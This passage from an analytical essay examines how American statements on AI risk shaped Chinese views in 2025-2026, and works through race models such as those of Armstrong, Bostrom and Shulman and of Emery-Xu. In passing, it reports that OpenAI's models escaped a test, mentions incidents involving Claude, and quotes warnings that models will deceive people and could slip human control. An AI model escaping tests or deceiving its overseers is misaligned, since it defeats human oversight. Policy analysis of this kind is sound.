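Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing on 15 September that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. Guo had complained about fearmongering the day before, but the two statements do not really conflict, because China objected to a slowdown on American terms and still wanted to talk.

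Xi met Trump in Washington on 24 September and said in his opening remarks that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The White House announced the next day that the two countries had set up a channel to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and would hold a follow-up exchange in November. In May Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. The White House was still presenting the channel as an achievement in late September, which suggests slow progress.

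The White House reported that the two sides also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, and that this made aggressive joint action very difficult.

On 29 September, American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

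The accord answers the charge of carelessness better than any speech, because auditors cost money and may find things that companies would rather hide. It also came from the White House, whereas the September warnings came from business. But auditors who report only to the company or to Washington do nothing to reassure Beijing, so the accord would be a stronger signal if they published their findings.

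Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Trump said they had agreed "to do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports these details and quotes Trump in its title as saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super."

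Trump had moved some distance from "very negative forces" in two months. A Chinese response to his new tone would have been the best available evidence of whether American rhetoric matters, since he speaks for the government and was not asking for new chip controls. But the official Chinese record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little. Beijing may have been unimpressed, or may have preferred not to publicise commitments that officials still had to define.

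| American words or event | Chinese reply | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| May: agreement to restart talks, with Bessent stressing misuse by non-state actors | Experts cautiously hopeful; Cai rejects rules written only by Americans | Neither, with a trace of containment |
| July: OpenAI reports that its models escaped a test | Zhong says America's neglect of safety could "derail" AI | Recklessness |
| 6–8 September: warnings from Pachocki and Anthropic researchers | Guancha and the Global Times relay them | Neither |
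| 12 September: Amodei proposes a slowdown and chip controls | Guo complains of fearmongering; the Global Times of a "Cold War playbook" | Containment |
| 13 September: Trump dismisses "very negative forces" | Xin says safety may be pushed aside | Containment leading to recklessness |
| 15 September: Johnson rules out a moratorium | Ma, Li and Zhou see the same motive as in "slow down" | Containment |
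| 20 November: Trump speaks of "joint guardrails" | Short official record of the meeting | Unclear |

### *Qiushi* on human survival

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* itself published an article which, as jacquesthibs reported, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion means AI systems rapidly improving themselves or building better successors. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence.

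Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The *Qiushi* article, which addressed party officials, did not call for slower development, and it may represent the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. In June, *Qiushi*'s website had carried Hongqi Wengao's *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger* (2026), in which one contributor called panic about machines replacing people a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement.

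American statements about AI danger could explain part of the change. The September debate was prominent, Chinese media had covered it, and the *Qiushi* article appeared two months later. The Chinese press had also had time to separate the danger from the American proposals for dealing with it. The article accepted something like the Americans' view of the danger but left out their proposals. Someone who dismissed the whole debate as a trick to restrain China would have had no reason to do that.

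The abilities of new models probably explain the change in Chinese readings better than American talk of danger does. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May that official Chinese thinking on AI safety had evolved "largely in response to the development of the technology". The speaker added that the government had moved the subject much higher on its agenda but had not made up its mind. After that, OpenAI's models escaped their test, and Chinese developers began to speak openly about self-improving AI. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese companies, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reported, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement a very plain idea. A party journal could hardly treat an intelligence explosion as an American fantasy when Chinese companies were discussing how to build self-improving systems.

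Chinese scientists had also been warning about AI's dangers at home for years. The ChinaTalk speaker gave them some of the credit, saying that groups in China had raised these issues and gained some attention from leaders. In January, the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, published *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed (Guancha, 2026, *The Risk of AI Replacing Humans Has Always Existed*). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, was looking for encouraging examples, but these scientists' concern is well documented elsewhere.

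The scientists had not always won the argument. According to an earlier issue of *AI Safety in China*, a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. By November, *Qiushi* was treating a similar danger as a threat to human survival. The scientists had been making their arguments throughout, so the main change was in the evidence they could point to.

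Much of that evidence came from American companies. OpenAI disclosed the escape from its test, and Anthropic reported the incidents involving Claude. American statements thus probably did affect Chinese thinking about AI danger, mostly through facts about the technology and much less through attitudes towards it. None of this shows that Chinese leaders changed their minds about American intentions. A party official who became more afraid of AI after reading *Qiushi* could think better or worse of Washington as a result.

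The timing of the *Qiushi* article also fits a diplomatic purpose. If Xi planned to discuss guardrails with Trump on 19 November, an article published on 16 November would have helped officials understand why. The article cannot have been a reply to what Trump said afterwards.

### Why the test is weak

Most of the worried Americans ran or worked for companies, while Trump and Johnson kept talking about beating China. The dismissive words of 2025 had come from the vice president, a cabinet secretary and the White House. A Chinese analyst trying to judge the American government's intentions had no reason to discount what Vance had said because of what Amodei said. So official words may still matter a great deal, even though the warnings had no reassuring effect in September.

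The chip controls also make it impossible to isolate the effect of the warnings. Several Chinese critics attacked Amodei's essay without deciding whether they believed the part about danger. In a cleaner test, an American official would name loss of control as a shared danger and ask nothing of China that would leave it further behind. Trump's remarks after Shenzhen came closest, but they were vague and the Chinese government barely responded.

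Like other state media, the Global Times chooses the people it quotes, and its choices were odd for an article on the future of AI. Ma works on telecoms, Li and Zhou work on trade, and none of them is an AI safety researcher. The newspaper could have asked Zeng Yi or Xue Lan. The experts whose views Concordia AI collected in May know the subject better and were much less suspicious of talks. The Global Times articles were also in English, so they are mainly evidence of what Beijing wanted foreigners to hear.

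Diplomacy probably restrained the critics too. Guo spoke ten days before Xi was due at the White House, when it was safer to criticise an American company's proposal for a slowdown than to accuse the president of endangering humanity. Zhong's harsher article appeared in July, two months before the visit. The scarcity of accusations of recklessness in September may therefore reflect the timing of the visit as much as the critics' opinions.

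Chinese media also published foreigners who made the opposite case. On 27 October the website of the China Youth Daily republished an interview from The Paper, a Shanghai news site, with the French governance expert Nicolas Miailhe (Zhang, 2026, *Miailhe: What Should We Do if AI Has a 20 Per Cent Chance of Destroying Humanity?*). Miailhe said people would never accept such odds in aviation or medicine. He wanted China and the United States to agree on common limits for loss of control and misuse, starting with ways to detect and respond to incidents, and he hoped the year's last two summits, in Shenzhen and Florida, would help. The decision to publish the interview with the 20 per cent figure in its headline suggests that the editors did not see all talk of catastrophe as an American trap.

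Tsinghua CISS observed in 2026 that the Chinese and American governments increasingly treated AI safety as a strategic issue, but that mistrust between them had also grown. Some Americans saw the world AI organisation that China had launched in Shanghai as a rival to an American-led grouping. By then, suspicion of the other side's safety proposals was common in both Beijing and Washington.

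## Would a rival that thinks America reckless race harder or hold back?

A rival that thinks America reckless has a good reason to speed up, because a hasty America will probably win if the rival stays careful. It also has a good reason to hold back, because if both hurry, whoever wins is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Which reason is stronger depends mostly on what the rival wants, especially how much it would mind a safe American victory.

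### Careful or fast

Suppose the United States and a rival are equally capable, and each can develop AI carefully or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. A fast side beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. A fast winner causes a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time, and a careful winner 5 per cent of the time. The rival scores its own safe win as 1, a safe American win as 0.3 and a catastrophe as 0.

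If both sides are careful, the rival can expect

(0.5 × 0.95 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.6175.

The first term covers its own safe wins and the second covers America's. If the rival hurries while the United States is careful, it can expect

(0.8 × 0.6 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.537,

so it should be careful. Against a fast United States, the same sums give 0.334 for care and 0.39 for speed, so it should hurry.

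The rival therefore does best by matching the Americans. Compared with holding back, racing loses it 0.0805 if the Americans are careful and gains it 0.056 if they are fast, so racing is the better bet once the rival thinks a fast United States is more than about 59 per cent likely. Of the two imaginary analysts who heard Vance's speech, the one who was 50 per cent sure that America was reckless would recommend holding back, and the one who was 75 per cent sure would recommend racing.

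That conclusion assumes that only a reckless government would be fast. A thoughtless one would probably hurry too, and one that feared China might. A rival that allowed for all three might put the chance of America being fast well above 59 per cent before any American official spoke about safety. The speech would then lower the rival's opinion of the Americans without changing its policy.

The rival hurries when its opponent does because being careful would then do little to prevent a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both sides are careful, 33 per cent if one hurries and 40 per cent if both do. If the Americans hurry, the rival lowers the risk by only seven percentage points by being careful, and its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 20.

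*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme version of this logic. In its model, even the risk of an enormous catastrophe doesn't slow the race, because the catastrophe would harm both sides whoever caused it and so cancels out of each side's decision. In investment theory, by contrast, competitors should usually wait when a mistake would do great damage. The model's conclusion is too strong if a country's own care makes a real difference to the danger, as it does in the example when the other side is careful.

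### How much would the rival mind losing?

Now suppose that the rival expects to live quite comfortably with an American victory and scores it as 0.8.

| Value of a safe American win | United States | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Careful | 0.6175 | 0.537 |
| 0.3 | Fast | 0.334 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | Careful | 0.855 | 0.632 |
| 0.8 | Fast | 0.574 | 0.54 |

The rival now does better by being careful, whatever the Americans do. With the other numbers unchanged, its beliefs about American speed affect its choice only if the value it places on a safe American win is between about 0.02 and 0.61. It always hurries if the value is lower and never hurries if it is higher.

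A Chinese leader who expects the Americans to use a victory to contain China will put a low value on that victory, however safe it is. If that value falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold for hurrying drops from 59 per cent to 20 per cent. American talk of "dominance" could therefore make China race harder even if nobody in Beijing thinks the Americans are careless. Since Chinese officials complain much more about containment than about carelessness, this may well be the more important effect.

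The rival's choice also depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. If it scores a catastrophe as −1, as bad as its own victory is good, then care is slightly better than speed, even against a fast United States that it would hate to lose to. But fear of catastrophe can also favour speed. Suppose the rival thinks that a fast American winner would cause a catastrophe 70 per cent of the time, while its own engineers in a hurry would do so only 40 per cent of the time. Speed is then better against a fast United States, even if the rival scores a safe American win as 0.8, because winning is the best way to keep the technology from a developer more likely to cause a catastrophe.

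That last case is the most worrying because it can arise without hostility, if people believe their own side is more careful. Many people on both sides probably believe this. Dario Amodei's argument that an American lead would give American companies time to be careful is a version of that belief.

### What the published models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. To each team, its own safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and another team's safe win is worth 1 minus "enmity". The values of 0.3 and 0.8 in the example above correspond to enmities of 0.7 and 0.2.

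When nobody knows how capable any team is, the formula for safety is simple. Each team chooses

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity, *n* is the number of teams and *µ* is the highest capability a team could have. With two teams and *µ* equal to 1, an enmity of 0.7 gives a safety level of 0.71 and therefore a 29 per cent chance of disaster. An enmity of 0.2 gives complete safety. With five teams and an enmity of 0.7, the chance of disaster rises to 71 per cent.

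Armstrong and colleagues also found that sharing information can increase risk. If every team's capability is public, the leading team cuts its safety level to its lead divided by enmity, which is how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A leader with a close rival therefore takes large risks. But the model assumes that the teams already know each other's enmity and all consider a disaster equally bad, so no team can discover that a competitor is reckless.

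*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes this model more realistic by adding luck. In this version, the stronger performer usually wins but not always, and "decisiveness" measures how much a small lead improves a country's chances of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety brings a bigger reward. Unless decisiveness is high, the race is safer when countries know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because countries that can see they are far apart compete less.

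The uncertainty is again about what the rival can do, not how much risk it will accept. In an extension, though, Emery-Xu and colleagues let countries differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. They expected democracies to care more than autocracies, and found that a democracy will choose less safety against an autocracy that cuts corners than against another democracy. The mathematics is the same if the roles are reversed, so a careful China would also choose less safety against a careless America. This is the closest the model comes to addressing American recklessness, and it suggests that a rival would race harder.

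Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) studies a country that is behind its rival and must decide whether to use a risky technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivalry is moderate, or the country is far behind, it waits until it has caught up. If the rivalry is intense and the country is close behind, it uses the technology despite the risk. On this account, a larger American lead could make China more cautious, but hostility would make it less cautious.

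A more recent model allows a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In one setting, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about the technology. The paper's formulas then imply that two equally capable countries will each pause if the other does, provided that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But a country will pause while the other races only if a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad.

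Between those two figures, each country does what it expects the other to do, as in the worked example. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", and an American reputation for recklessness would do the most damage here. They left for future research the question of what each side believes about the other's view of the risk.

They also argued that governments were taking loss of control more seriously, making a pause more plausible. Their evidence for this comes mainly from 2023 and 2024 and includes Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked before they published. Although it doesn't affect the algebra, two of the seven contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

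The advice to make defeat less frightening may not hold when countries have an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models countries that treat being overpowered by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and that countries that feared defeat less might be more tempted to break an agreement, because losing the race that followed would be less bad for them. In the worked example, by contrast, a careful country still risks losing, so fearing defeat less makes care more attractive. Reassurance about American intentions may therefore help most when there is no agreement to break.

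### An American story that could come true

These models begin with two countries already competing for one prize. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thinks that assumption is largely an American invention. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, and that the government mainly wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports. They argued that the real race to AGI was between American companies, which invoked China to resist regulation.

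Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's AI+ directive does not mention AGI, and its five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need to do.

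One argument is that the American belief that China is racing could fulfil itself. Acting on that belief, Americans would remove safeguards and try to slow China down. Chinese leaders would conclude that the United States wants a decisive advantage and won't stop, and they would start a race of their own, which would seem to prove the Americans right. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in October that China did not appear to be racing to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if the story took hold. They saw three dangers in such a race: America might lose it, it might start a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether.

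*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the incentives in a series of small tables, using numbers that only rank the outcomes. It starts with the usual case for racing, in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper lowers the 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. After those changes, a country gains nothing by racing against one that holds back, but it still does better to race if the other does. In this model, a false belief that the other side is racing could start a real race.

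The Cold War missile race suggests that claiming a lead can make a rival race harder. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", because Soviet leaders hoped that Americans who thought they were far behind would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were well ahead, and the United States sped up its missile production. In 1961 the Americans discovered that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. American officials who promise "dominance" in AI may likewise hope to discourage China, but may push it to race harder.

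The claim that China is not racing is well supported for 2025, but later evidence weakens it. By late 2026 Zhipu was openly aiming for a model that trains itself, and *Qiushi* was warning of an intelligence explosion. A secret programme might also leave few public traces, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. The accounts are not independent either. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work too. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Washington has not raced consistently, because it repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

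### What China would do anyway

The main reply is that China has its own reasons for developing AI quickly and would do so whatever Washington said about risk. In a plan published in 2017, almost eight years before Vance spoke in Paris, it set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Its government wants AI to raise growth and help with an ageing population. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes China as competing increasingly through innovation and platforms, with 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots and a leading position in open-source models.

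Chinese companies have commercial motives as well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective. A company with that goal needs customers and chips, and has little need to work out how the American government views catastrophic risk.

The chip controls affect China's effort more directly than any speech. They limit how fast Chinese developers can go and give Beijing a reason to build its own supply chain. They have these effects whether the Americans imposed them out of fear of AI, China or both. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that China's focus on spreading AI through the economy suits its strengths in industry, data and mid-level talent. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so they would find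 it hard to put all their resources into ever larger models even if Beijing asked them to.

The reply is persuasive about the size of China's effort. It also weakens the argument about self-fulfilment, because if China had not joined the race by 2025, years of American talk about a race had not led it to do so. But economic motives do not determine how long a laboratory tests a model before releasing it, or whether a government would accept a mutual pause. Beliefs about what the Americans will do could still sway those decisions.

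The answer also depends on what Chinese leaders expect AI to become. Amadori and colleagues distinguish three beliefs: that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, and that AI will transform work without overturning the world order. Leaders who hold the first belief will hate to lose and will watch American speed closely. Those who hold the second will think it hardly matters who wins and that the only good outcome is for everybody to stop. Those who hold the third can bear to lose and will see American recklessness as a fairly minor concern. China's AI+ directive fits the third belief best, so American dismissals of safety may have mattered less to Chinese leaders in 2025 than they would to a Chinese government that took superintelligence seriously.

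### A remark in Shanghai

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as the White House published its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, Transformer reports, a Chinese participant said the plan, with its opening line about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

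This is a second-hand report of one unnamed person's remark, and it describes an argument rather than a decision. The participant objected to the talk of dominance but did not say that the Americans were ignoring the risk of catastrophe. Someone who wants guardrails has a reason to tell an American visitor that American policy is getting in the way. China's own plan, released the same week, included safety proposals, so the advocates of safety had not lost the argument altogether.

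Still, the remark suggests a mechanism that the race models leave out. They treat a country as one player with a single set of preferences, but some people in China want to go faster and others want more care. American talk of winning gives the first group a good argument and embarrasses the second, even if no leader changes their mind about how reckless America is. The effect would be hard to see from outside because it would consist of rules that officials never proposed.

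### Other answers to a reckless America

Besides choosing its own speed, a rival that fears American carelessness could also help the Americans to be careful. Rendall and colleagues note that no country gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the worked example, a careful rival that halved the danger from a fast American winner would raise its own expected score from 0.334 to 0.382, even though it would still lose four times out of five.

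A rival could also try to stop the American project. Under a proposal that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, countries would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. A government convinced that the Americans were about to cause a catastrophe would have a strong motive to carry out such a threat, even if it was not racing and did not want to win. It might also be mistaken about what was happening inside a particular data centre.
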